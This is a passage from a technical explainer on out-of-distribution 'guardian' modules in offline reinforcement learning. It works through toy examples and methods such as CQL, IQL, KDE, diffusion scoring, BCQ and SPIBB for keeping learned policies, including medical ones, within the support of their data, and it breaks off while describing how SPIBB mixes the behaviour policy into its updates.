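# Out-of-distribution guardians for offline reinforcement learning: how checks on unfamiliar actions constrain learned policies, and where they fail

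## Why does a policy learned from a fixed dataset need a check on unfamiliar actions?

In offline reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying any out itself. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, adjusting its decisions according to the rewards it receives. Trial and error is fine for a video game, but nobody would let a half-trained program choose doses in an intensive care unit. The hospital does, however, already hold the treatment histories of its past patients. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives health care, sales dialogue and robotics as examples of fields where existing records could replace experiments.

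The program is meant to make better decisions than the doctors in the record, so it must sometimes act differently from them. The record holds no direct evidence of what would happen if it did. The tutorial treats such "what if" questions as the core of the problem. An out-of-distribution guardian is a module that addresses one part of it. It estimates how well the recorded data support an action and keeps the program from relying on actions with too little support.

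### States, actions and Q-values

At each step, the decision-maker observes a state s (such as a patient's vital signs), takes an action a (a dose), receives a reward r (a number that measures how well things went) and arrives in a next state s′. The dataset is a list of such steps. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the behaviour policy is the policy of whoever or whatever chose the actions in the dataset, such as a doctor, a driver or an older controller.

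The learner tries to maximise total reward, and later rewards count for less. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the estimated total discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the classic method for finding these numbers, applies one rule again and again, the Bellman backup:

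Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

The rule sets an action's new value to the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It therefore builds estimates from other estimates, which is called bootstrapping. A table can hold the Q-values in small problems, but in large ones they are computed by a neural network, which returns a number for any state and action, even if its training data contained nothing similar.

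The reward and the next state s′ in this rule come from the dataset, but the action a′ may not come from it, because the maximum is over every action available in s′, including actions the dataset doesn't contain for that state.

### How one wrong guess spreads

In the smallest possible case, a single state always leads back to itself, and the discount factor is 0.9. The log contains only action A, which gives a reward of 1 each time, so its true value is 10. Another action, B, is available but never appears in the log. The network still outputs a value for B, which happens to be 15.

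The backup for A is now 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. The undocumented action B has introduced an error of 4.5 into the value of A, which is well documented. The policy picks B because 15 is higher than 14.5. If B's true reward is 0, which nobody could know from the log alone, the policy earns 0 at every step, even though the data contained enough evidence to earn 1.

If the algorithm masks B, the maximum runs over A only, and the backup becomes Q(A) ← 1 + 0.9 × Q(A). Q(A) converges to 10, the correct value, and the policy picks A.

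An online learner would correct this error without a mask. It would pick B, receive a reward of 0, and lower B's value to 0 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. A would then look best at 14.5, but its own backup would lower it to 14.05, then to about 13.6. With both actions in the data, further backups would bring the values down to their true levels, which are 10 for A and 9 for B (no reward now, then A forever). Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that online learners correct such errors by trying the action and observing its actual value. An offline learner never tries B, so more training on the same log only repeats the backup from 15.

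| Setting | Value of A | Value of B | Policy picks | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, no check | 14.5 | 15 | B | 0 |
| Offline, B masked | 10 | ignored | A | 1 |
| Online | 10 | 9 | A | 1 |

Realistic problems are worse than this toy case in two ways. First, there are usually many unlogged actions, and the maximum selects the one with the largest overestimate. A guess that is too low can at most make the policy miss a good action, while a guess that is too high steers the policy. Second, a network's outputs move together. If training raises A's value and the guess for B rises with it, always staying 20 percent higher, then each backup multiplies A's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and adds 1, so the values grow without limit. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) observed diverging values in simulated robots and named the problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without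 Exploration*.

### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues used the term extrapolation error for the error that enters a Q-value when the backup uses an action a′ that is rare or missing in the data for state s′. They traced it to three related causes. The simplest is missing data. The second is a biased sample of outcomes. If the log contains a risky action only once, and it happened to go well, the backup is computed as if the good outcome were certain. The third is that training fits the network most closely where the log is dense, while the new policy may mostly visit states and actions where the log is sparse. Later work on learned models of the environment faces the same problem, because a model's predictions also go wrong where data are absent, so this report uses the term for both.

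The simplest form of their remedy is the mask from the example, which restricts the maximum in the backup to actions that the log contains for state s′.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) used pairs of learners of identical design to separate the damage caused by the backup from the damage caused by the network's guesses themselves. In each pair, an active learner played Atari games and learned from its own play, while a passive learner trained on the same data in the same order and chose moves only when the researchers tested it. The passive learner generally failed to learn adequately from data that sufficed for the active learner. Across 57 games, the two came to prefer different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values,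 and this overestimation grew during training.

Ostrovski and colleagues then gave the passive learner the backup targets that the active one had computed. This eliminated the overestimation, but the passive learner still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that the problem comes from how a network extrapolates from data that cover some actions poorly, and that bootstrapping amplifies it but does not cause it. The gap between the two learners narrowed when the active one played more randomly, which put a wider range of actions into the data.

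In the looping example, their result corresponds to a case where A has its correct value of 10 and the guess for B is 10.5. Neither value looks inflated, but the policy still picks B. Both the backup and the final choice of action therefore need a mask.

### Support and out-of-distribution actions

Masking every action outside the log is easy when there are only two actions. It doesn't work for a continuous dose, because the log will hardly ever contain the same state and dose twice, so requiring an exact match would rule out nearly every dose. The check should instead test whether the process that produced the data would take such an action at all.

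The support in a given state is the set of actions that the behaviour policy would take there. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as all actions to which the behaviour policy gives a probability above some small threshold. Actions inside the support are in-distribution, and those outside it are out-of-distribution (OOD).

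An action can be in-distribution and still be missing from the log. Suppose doctors give one in every thousand patients of a given kind a certain dose. A log of 200 such patients will contain no case of it about 82 percent of the time. Someone who has only the log cannot tell this dose from one that no doctor would ever give. The support is a property of the data-collecting process, so any practical method has to estimate it from a finite sample.

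### What makes a module a guardian

A guardian is a module, separate from the policy, that makes this estimate and acts on it. It has three parts:

- a novelty score, which is a number for each candidate action that rises as the data around the action thin out;
- a threshold, beyond which the guardian flags the action as OOD;
- a consequence for flagged actions, such as a ban, a deduction from the reward or a substitute action.

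The mask in the looping example is the crudest kind of guardian. It scores an action by how often the action occurs in the log, sets its threshold between zero and one occurrences, and so excludes any action that never occurs there.

The term "OOD guardian" comes from *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced OGSRL, a method for treating sepsis. Its guardian fits a tight envelope around the recorded state-action pairs and flags any pair outside it. OGSRL then limits how often, in expectation, a policy may leave the envelope. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "guardian" to CORMPO, a method for weaning patients off heart pumps, and describes the sepsis work as the closest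 to its own. CORMPO estimates how densely the data cover a state-action pair and deducts from the reward when the density falls below a threshold. Its successor GORMPO, from *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the "density-based guardian" and tries more flexible density estimators.

Only a small group of papers uses "guardian" in this sense, and the term is not a settled category. Many older papers combine a score, a threshold and a consequence without using the word, and other researchers use it for something else. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), the guardian is an expert driving policy with a switch, which takes over when the expert would be unlikely to choose the learner's action. That design has all three parts, but it compares the action with a live expert instead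 of a dataset. In *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the guardian replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a set of predefined rules permits. It does not estimate how well a dataset supports the action.

### Methods that contain no detector

Two of the best-known offline algorithms deal with extrapolation error without flagging anything.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, changes what the network minimises in training. To the usual Bellman error, the gap between a Q-value and its backup, CQL adds this term:

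α × (average Q-value of actions from a broad or policy-like distribution − average Q-value of logged actions)

Minimising the sum lowers Q-values in general and raises them again for actions in the data. In the looping example, A's recorded rewards keep its value steady, but the log has no data to counter the downward push on B, so B's value falls below A's and the policy picks A. The weight α sets the strength of the push. According to the overview in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations often fix α between 1 and 10, or adjust it automatically during training to keep the values cautious but not uselessly low.

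Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates the Q-network on an unlogged action. It replaces the maximum in the backup with V, a separate estimate of the value of the better logged actions in a state. IQL fits V to the Q-values of the logged actions but weights errors unequally. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when the Q-value is above V as when it is equally far below. If a state has two equally frequent logged actions with Q-values of 10 and 4, ordinary averaging gives 7, while this weighting gives 9.4. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the dataset's support. The policy then learns by imitating logged actions, with more weight on those whose Q-values exceed V.

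Unlike either algorithm, a guardian outputs a verdict on a particular action, which a doctor or engineer could inspect or another system could use. It can also work alongside these algorithms. Yan and colleagues attached theirs to several training algorithms, including CQL.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A guardian measures whether the data support an action. Its novelty score indicates whether the action would do harm only to the extent that the actions the behaviour policy usually took happen to reveal this.

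Unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of danger. Competent doctors avoid dangerous treatments, so these are rare in their records, and a detector of rare actions will catch many of them. In the heart-pump data of Tumay and colleagues, for instance, records are sparse where pump support is low and the patient is unstable. But the overlap depends on whose decisions were recorded. If a hospital routinely gave too much fluid, a guardian will pass that treatment because it is familiar. A guardian may also flag a dose slightly smaller than anyone has tried, even though it may be harmless.

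Yan and colleagues use their guardian to handle unreliable predictions and add separate, explicit medical limits to address danger. Blood oxygen saturation must be at least 92 percent, and urine output must be at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. These limits apply even where data are plentiful, because the recorded treatments may have been unsafe.

Shielding, an older family of safety methods, permits only actions from which the system can still meet a safety requirement, so someone has to define what counts as unsafe. The offline version in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs a list of safe and unsafe states in addition to the dataset. A guardian needs only the dataset, which makes it easier to build, but it can flag an action only as unfamiliar, not as unsafe.

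The terms "false alarm" and "miss" are ambiguous in the same way. A false alarm can mean that the guardian flagged an action the data support, or that it flagged an unsupported action that would have done no harm. In the second case, the detector worked as designed. A miss can be an unsupported action that the guardian let through, or a harmful one that it let through because the action is common in the data. Better density estimation can reduce errors in detecting unsupported actions, but it cannot help the guardian catch a harmful treatment that is common in the data.

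## How does a guardian decide that an action is unsupported by the data?

Researchers have built novelty scores from counts, distances to recorded cases, and several kinds of neural network. A score can measure how unusual the action is given the state or how unusual the state and action are as a pair, and this choice can change whether the guardian judges the action unsupported.

### The action alone, or the state and action together

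An action-level check uses p(a | s), the probability of the action in the current state. A state-action check uses p(s, a), the probability of the whole pair, which also depends on how common the state is:

p(s, a) = p(s) · p(a | s)

An action-level check and a state-action check can disagree about which of two actions is more familiar. For example, a log might hold 50,000 records of a common condition, with an unusual drug given in 50 of them, and 20 records of a rare condition, with the same standard drug given in all 20. Given the patient's condition, the unusual drug has a probability of 0.001 and the standard drug a probability of 1, so an action-level check rates the standard drug as far more familiar. A state-action check rates the unusual drug as more familiar because 50 records support it, compared with 20 for the standard drug.

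Both rankings are valid. An action-level check measures how far the policy departs from normal practice. A state-action check addresses extrapolation error more directly, since 50 recorded outcomes allow a better estimate than 20. Many of the scoring techniques work for either check, depending on the inputs the designer chooses.

| Novelty score | What it usually rates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
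| Visit count | State and action | A short list of distinct states and actions |
| Behaviour probability | Action given state | A model of the behaviour policy |
| Kernel density or neighbour distance | State and action | A sensible distance between cases |
| Polynomial region | State and action | A heavy optimisation |
| Variational autoencoder | Either | One trained network pair |
| Normalizing flow or neural ODE | Either | An invertible network |
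| Diffusion reconstruction error | Either | A denoising network |
| Ensemble disagreement | State and action | Several trained networks |
| Random network distillation | Either | One fixed and one trained network |

GORMPO scores the action together with the next state that the dynamics model predicts. Tumay and colleagues preferred this to the probability of the next state given the current state and action, which does not measure how often that state and action occur in the data. They acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish between starting states that lead to the same next state under the same action. The score also depends on the dynamics model. If the model wrongly predicts that an unstable patient will be stable an hour later, the guardian rates the pair as familiar.

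### Counts and behaviour probabilities

The mask in the looping example used the simplest score, n(s, a), which is the number of times the pair appears in the log. A guardian can also require a higher minimum count, or use 1/√n(s, a) as a graded score. The square root is used because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. A pair with 100 records scores 0.1, and one with 4 records scores 0.5.

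Grouping similar values makes repeats more likely, but counting still fails when states are detailed. The sepsis data of Yan and colleagues describe each patient with 13 changing features and each treatment with two doses. Dividing each of these 15 numbers into three levels gives 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, combinations. The data cover 18,923 intensive care stays of at most 18 four-hour steps, or at most 340,614 records, so at least 97 percent of the combinations never appear. Coarser levels would leave a smaller share empty, but they would treat quite different patients as identical.

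A model of the behaviour policy avoids the empty cells by generalising between similar states. It learns to predict the logged action and outputs an estimated probability π̂(a | s) for each option. A guardian can then flag an action when

π̂(a | s) / max π̂(a′ | s) < τ, with the maximum over all actions a′

If the estimated probabilities of three drugs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and τ is 0.3, the guardian flags the third drug because its ratio to the most probable drug is about 0.17. With a ratio, the guardian doesn't flag actions just because there are many options. If 100 actions are equally common, each has a probability of only 0.01 but a ratio of 1, so they all pass.

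The weakness of this check is that it passes at least one action in every state, even a state unlike anything in the log. The probabilities must still add up to 1 there, so some action is always the most probable and has a ratio of 1.

Continuous doses add a second difficulty, because the model must fit a curve over all possible doses. If half the doctors give a low dose and half a high one, a single bell curve peaks in the middle, at a dose nobody gives. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier detectors partly for this reason. Its method, DOSER, replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model.

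### Distances to recorded cases

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bump on every recorded case and adds the bumps up:

p(x) = (1/N) · Σ K_h(x − xᵢ)

Here x is the candidate pair, the xᵢ are the N recorded pairs, K is the shape of the bump (usually a bell curve) and h, the bandwidth, is its width. If the bump is narrow, only near-copies of recorded pairs get a high density, while widening it blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar pairs. In CORMPO, Tumay and colleagues set the bandwidth to 1 and use the 100 nearest neighbours from a training set of 12,051 samples. Their novelty score is τ − log p(s, a), which is positive when the log-density is below the threshold τ.

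A cruder method measures only the distance to the nearest record. One odd record, such as a typing error, then makes everything near it look familiar. Tumay and colleagues criticise single-neighbour methods as prone to bias. Averaging over many neighbours reduces the influence of any one record.

Distances become less informative as the number of inputs grows. The heart-pump task has 73 inputs: 12 measurements at each of six time points, plus one pump level. If all inputs have the same scale, the pump level is one of 73 terms in the squared distance. With a bandwidth of 1, moving the pump level two standard deviations away from the neighbours' level lowers the log-density by 2. Ordinary differences between patients in the other 72 inputs can easily change the log-density by more. Such a guardian may be better at detecting unusual patients than unusual actions, unless its designer gives the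 action extra weight.

### A region around the data

The guardian in OGSRL, the sepsis method, draws a boundary instead of estimating a density at every point. Yan and colleagues describe the boundary with a polynomial. They collect all products of the inputs up to degree d (such as 1, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂ and x₁²) in a list e(x) and define

q(x) = e(x)ᵀ P e(x)

where P is a matrix that keeps q from ever being negative. The guardian accepts a pair if q(x) ≤ 1. The accepted region is called a polynomial sublevel set. To fit it, an optimiser looks for the P that makes the region as small as possible (formally, it minimises log det P⁻¹, a stand-in for volume) while leaving no more than a chosen share α of the recorded pairs outside.

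With d = 1, the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched and tilted ball. If the data form two separate clusters, an ellipsoid around both also covers the gap between them. Higher degrees allow more complicated shapes, but the matrix P grows quickly. For the 15 numbers in the sepsis data, it has 9,316 free entries at d = 2 and 333,336 at d = 3.

Yan and colleagues chose the polynomial because its structure lets them prove properties of the guardian. But they consider the optimisation too computationally heavy for datasets above about 50,000 pairs, and their experiments use a kernel density estimate (KDE) instead. They use a binary search to find the density cut-off that puts a share of recorded pairs close to α below it. The sepsis results therefore come from a thresholded KDE rather than the polynomial region in the theory.

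### Autoencoders and flows

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a case x into a short code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the case from the code. Familiar cases should survive this better than unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. A VAE also gives a lower bound on the log-density:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

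The first term of the VAE's training objective measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input. The second penalizes codes that deviate from the standard normal distribution p(z). A conditional VAE also receives the state but reconstructs only the action, so it checks whether the action is unusual for that state. According to Wang and colleagues, VAEs produce over-smoothed reconstructions and poorly model data with several separate peaks, so unusual actions may not stand out.

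A normalizing flow computes the density of its fitted distribution exactly. It is an invertible network f that moves the data, point by point, into a simple bell-shaped cloud:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is high if the case lands near the middle of the cloud. The second corrects for stretching. If f doubles the width of a region, the density there was twice as high before the stretch. GORMPO includes a flow called RealNVP, whose layers are designed to make the determinant in the second term easy to compute.

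A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) makes the same kind of transformation as a continuous movement instead of a series of layers. Starting from a point z(0) in the simple cloud, it follows a learned velocity f until it reaches the case x, and adds up the spreading along the way:

log p(x) = log p₀(z(0)) − ∫₀¹ Tr(∂f/∂z) dν

The trace, Tr, measures how fast neighbouring points move apart at each moment ν. This method takes more computation per case because a solver has to follow the path step by step. In both methods, the exact formula describes the distribution the network has learned, which may differ from the one that produced the data. Such models can also assign high likelihood to data unlike their training data.

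### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Wang and colleagues use this skill as a test of familiarity. DOSER takes a candidate action a₀, adds random noise ε scaled by σ, and asks the denoising network D to recover the original action from the noisy one and the state s. The novelty score is the distance between the original and the result:

E(s, a₀) = ‖a₀ − D(a₀ + σε, σ, s)‖

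DOSER trains a diffusion model only on logged actions, so the model moves noisy actions towards those that are common in the given state. Common actions come back nearly unchanged, so DOSER flags actions that come back substantially different. This checks each action with a single pass through the network. DOSER also trains a second diffusion model on states alone, which it uses to help sort flagged actions into promising and harmful ones.

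The amount of noise matters. Suppose half the doctors give a dose of 2 and half give a dose of 8. A network trained on squared error ideally returns the average of the possible original doses, weighted by how likely each is. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the draw is +0.5, a dose of 8 becomes 8.5 and the network returns 8, for an error of 0. A dose of 5, which no doctor gives, becomes 5.5. The network also returns 8 for it, for an error of 3, so the score fully separates the two doses.

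With noise of standard deviation 10 and a draw of +10, the dose of 8 becomes 18 and the network returns about 6.1, an error of 1.9. The dose of 5 becomes 15 and the network returns about 5.9, an error of 0.9. The dose of 5, which nobody gives, now looks more familiar than the common dose of 8. DOSER draws its noise levels at random from a distribution centred on 0.5, for actions that range from −1 to 1 in the main simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that varying the noise level makes detection more robust than fixing it.

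Wang and colleagues also compared their score, the reconstruction error, with data density. On an artificial mixture of four bell-shaped clusters, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the true negative log-density. On one simulated running task, where the true density is unknown, its correlation with a VAE's estimate was 0.78. The second result is harder to interpret because they consider VAEs unreliable on such data.

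GORMPO also offers a diffusion model, but scores cases by an approximate likelihood instead of the reconstruction error. To save time, it sums over only about 20 to 50 of the roughly 1,000 denoising steps. In tests on simulated robots, Tumay and colleagues found that this model separated ordinary from altered cases less well than the other four density estimators they tried. The network's predicted noise had almost the same overall distribution for both kinds of case. They suggest that the shortened calculation may be partly to blame, and note that comparing each case with its own reconstruction might still work. The two papers used different tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but knowing that a detector is "diffusion-based" is clearly not enough to predict how well it will work.

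### Disagreement between networks

Instead of modelling the data, a guardian can look for places where predictions become unreliable. In an ensemble, several networks f₁ to f_K learn the same task, such as predicting the next state, from different random starting points. The score is the spread of their predictions around their average f̄:

u(s, a) = (1/K) · Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

The networks in an ensemble should agree where data are plentiful and extrapolate differently elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that needs less computation because it uses a single network. It switches off a random part of the network on each pass and measures how much the output varies.

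The usual objection is that these scores confuse uncertainty from too little data with randomness in the outcomes. One drug might always lower blood pressure by 10 points, while another lowers it by either 0 or 20 at random. If there are equally many records of each, networks trained on different samples will disagree more about the second drug, although the data support both equally well. Tumay and colleagues give this as a reason for using density in CORMPO, arguing that in noisy settings uncertainty penalties fall on familiar cases and needlessly restrict the policy.

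Random network distillation compares just two networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, ĝ, learns to copy its outputs on the logged pairs. The score is the copying error:

u(s, a) = ‖ĝ(s, a) − g(s, a)‖²

Because g is fixed, random outcomes in the environment cannot inflate the error. The method also needs no model of the behaviour policy. But a good copy may match g even on inputs it was not trained on, in which case unfamiliar actions receive low scores. The error also has no natural scale, so the threshold has to be set from the data.

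### Four detectors on a simple task

On a one-dimensional task, Wang and colleagues compared four detectors: DOSER's diffusion score, an ensemble of five dynamics models, dropout with 20 passes, and the reconstruction error of a conditional VAE. An agent moves along a line between −10 and 10, in steps of at most 1 in either direction, and earns more the closer it is to 0. They generated two datasets of 500,000 steps each by adding random noise to the best step, up to 0.05 in the expert dataset and up to 0.5 in the medium dataset.

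In Wang and colleagues' heat maps, the diffusion score separated supported from unsupported actions across the whole space. The ensemble often misclassified unsupported actions as familiar, and dropout was similarly unreliable. The VAE did better than both but worse than diffusion. They give no error rates for this test, although they knew the true support and could have counted the mistakes.

The paper's explanations are also open to question. It says the ensemble failed because it does not separate noise from lack of knowledge. But if the next position is simply the old position plus the step, five networks may agree about an unlogged step because they have all learned to add. Their disagreement would then be low because their predictions are right. The paper attributes the VAE's failure to its difficulty with distributions that have several peaks, yet each position on the line has only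 one best step, so the data have no separate peaks. The comparison also mixes prediction targets, since the ensemble predicted next states while the dropout network predicted Q-values.

Wang and colleagues then compared diffusion with the conditional VAE on simulated robots from D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets. Each detector used only its reconstruction error, and diffusion did better on every dataset they tried. They also tested the diffusion score on three anomaly-detection datasets from outside reinforcement learning. Its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was higher than the best earlier method's on two datasets (0.990 against 0.984, and 0.955 against 0.520) and lower on the third (0.931 against 0.989).

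### Choosing the threshold

Novelty scores from different models can have very different scales. In GORMPO's experiments, the average negative log-likelihood on the same held-out data for a simulated walking robot was −21 for RealNVP and about 750,000 for diffusion. No fixed cut-off could suit both, so designers usually set the threshold at a percentile of the recorded cases' scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile of novelty flags the 1 percent of recorded cases with the highest scores. For a density, where low values indicate unfamiliar cases, the equivalent threshold is the 1st percentile.

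The percentage flagged as unsupported varies widely between guardians. GORMPO flags 1 percent of its validation cases. DOSER flags 1 percent on varied datasets, 20 percent on most of the narrow datasets that contain expert behaviour, and up to 40 percent on a robot-hand task. Wang and colleagues reason that narrow data need a strict threshold to avoid missing unsupported actions, but that such a threshold flags too many supported actions when the data are varied. CORMPO places its threshold at the 20th percentile of density for synthetic patients and the 35th for real ones. Tumay and colleagues chose the higher value because the real training and validation data were distributed differently.

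The threshold also depends on which cases are used to compute the percentile. In a KDE, each training case raises the estimated density at its own location, so it looks more familiar than a new case of the same kind would. A threshold computed on the training cases will therefore flag more than the intended share of new, ordinary cases. CORMPO and GORMPO avoid this by using held-out data, while OGSRL and DOSER use the same data they fitted the detector to.

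A percentile threshold controls how often the guardian flags supported actions (false alarms), but not how often it passes unsupported ones (misses). Measuring the miss rate requires examples of unsupported actions. The log by definition has none, so researchers usually create them by adding noise to logged cases.

### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step adds up over a trajectory. Patient records in the sepsis data have at most 18 steps. If alarms are independent, the chance that an ordinary trajectory of that length triggers at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 16.5 percent.

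| False alarms per step | Ordinary 18-step trajectories with at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 98.2% |

To keep the share of trajectories with a false alarm at 1 percent, the guardian must raise only about one false alarm per 1,800 steps. In simulated robot tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step makes at least one false alarm per episode almost certain.

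Real alarms cluster within patients, because a patient who looks unusual now will probably still look unusual in four hours. Fewer trajectories therefore contain an alarm than if alarms were independent. The average stays at 0.18 alarms per trajectory, even in the extreme case where 1 percent of patients trigger an alarm at every step and the rest never do. An occasional unjustified alarm does little harm if it only deducts a small amount from the reward, but a guardian that halts treatment at the first alarm would interrupt many ordinary cases.

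### Good ranking, poor classification

Papers often summarise a detector by its ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported case receives a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen supported one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it contains no information about the threshold.

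Suppose 100 supported cases score between 1 and 2, and 100 unsupported cases score between 3 and 4. The ROC AUC is 1, but the guardian's accuracy still depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, it classifies every case correctly. With a threshold of 5 it passes everything, and with a threshold of 0.5 it flags everything, so in both cases it is right half the time.

DOSER shows a milder version of this. Wang and colleagues took 5,000 state-action pairs from D4RL, made a copy of each with random noise added to the action, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile.

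| Size of the noise | Noisy actions flagged | Original actions flagged | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.9% | 0.964 |
| 1.0 | 96.6% | 0.9% | 0.998 |
| 5.0 | 100% | 0.9% | 1.000 |

At the lowest noise level, the ranking is excellent, yet 2,090 of the 5,000 noisy actions pass. Some of these may not be real misses, because the noise may have turned them into other actions that the data support. The perfect result at the highest level means little, because that much noise pushes most actions far outside the range from −1 to 1 that the robots accept. Small deviations are a more relevant test, since a policy that improves on its data will often propose actions just beyond those in the data.

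Tumay and colleagues found larger gaps when they tested GORMPO's density estimators on simulated robots. They took five trajectories per task, added shifted noise to both states and actions, and mixed the altered cases with the originals. KDE had a high ROC AUC but classified near chance, which they attributed to a conservative threshold. The neural ODE flagged nearly all the altered cases but also about half of the originals, although its threshold was meant to flag only 1 percent of ordinary data. Five trajectories are a small and highly correlated sample, so a few unusual runs may explain part of this. Still, a percentile that holds on the validation data may not hold on new cases, so a guardian's false-alarm rate needs checking on complete new trajectories before anyone relies on it.

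## How is the guardian's verdict used while the policy is being trained?

A guardian's flag affects the policy only if the learning algorithm acts on it. The algorithm can drop the flagged action, leave the decision to the behaviour policy, end a model-generated trajectory early, apply a penalty, limit the number of flagged actions, or lower a Q-value. These choices lead to different policies even when the detector is the same.

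### A rare action with two lucky records

A small change to the looping example lets us compare all of these methods. A single state still leads back to itself, and the discount factor is still 0.9. The log now holds 100 steps. Action A appears 98 times and always gives a reward of 1. Action B appears twice and gives a reward of 2 or −2 with equal chance. Its average reward is therefore 0, but both logged rewards happen to be 2.

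A learner without a guardian estimates that B gives a reward of 2 at every step. It computes Q(B) = 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 and Q(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so it always picks B and gets an average reward of 0. Always picking A would give a reward of 1 per step.

In this example, an action counts as unsupported if it makes up less than 10 percent of the log. The behaviour policy sometimes takes B, but two records are too few to judge B.

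### Removing actions from the backup

A filter takes flagged actions out of the maximum in the Bellman backup. Fujimoto and colleagues built the first well-known deep-learning version, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), for continuous actions. A generative model trained on the log proposes n actions for the state, a₁ to aₙ. A second network, ξ, shifts each proposal slightly to improve it, and the Q-network picks the best result:

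π(s) = the aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q-value

The backup chooses the next action in the same way. BCQ imitates the log when it uses one proposal and no shift, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when it uses very many proposals and large shifts.

The number of proposals therefore acts as a hidden threshold. If the generative model reproduces the action frequencies in the log, B appears about 18 percent of the time among 10 proposals and about 87 percent of the time among 100. The policy chooses B whenever it appears, because B's Q-value is inflated. With 10 proposals, the policy would therefore take B about nine times as often as the behaviour policy did.

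The version for discrete actions, from *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), has an explicit cutoff instead. It uses the relative probability described earlier and allows only actions that pass it:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ with π̂(a′ | s′) / max π̂(· | s′) > τ

The same restriction applies when the policy picks an action. B's ratio is 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02, which is below τ = 0.3, so the rule excludes B. Q(A) then converges to 10, and the policy always picks A. At τ = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 only the most common action remains.

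*LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) builds the filter into the policy itself. It trains a decoder that turns a random point z from a simple region, such as a ball, into an action resembling those in the log. The policy then chooses z instead of the action. As long as z stays inside that region and the decoder is accurate, the policy cannot produce an unsupported action, so no separate module has to flag one.

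This guarantees only that the behaviour policy could have taken the action. In the example, 2 percent of the ball would decode to B, and the policy could always choose a point there. Zhang and colleagues show a related failure in a simple navigation task. Their agent stayed within the support but got stuck at a wall because it settled on a false peak in the learned Q-values.

Their remedy rewards the policy for staying random. For fixed Q-values, the best policy then chooses each point z with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets the weight of this reward. Since B's Q-value is 1 higher than A's, the policy would pick B about 5 percent of the time with α = 1, but more than 99 percent of the time with α = 0.1. Randomness limits how far the policy can exploit an error in the Q-values, but only if α is large compared with the error.

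### Returning to the behaviour policy

A filter gives a flagged action a probability of zero. Laroche and colleagues proposed a milder rule in 2019 in their method SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. Where the log has too few records of an action, the new policy copies the behaviour policy:

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) if n(s, a) < N

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, n(s, a) is the number of records and N is the minimum count. SPIBB gives all the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions. The backup uses the same mixture:

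Q(s, a) ← r + γ · [Σ π_b(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′) + m · max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum is over the rare actions, the maximum is over the well-recorded ones, and m is the total probability that the behaviour policy assigns to the well-recorded actions.

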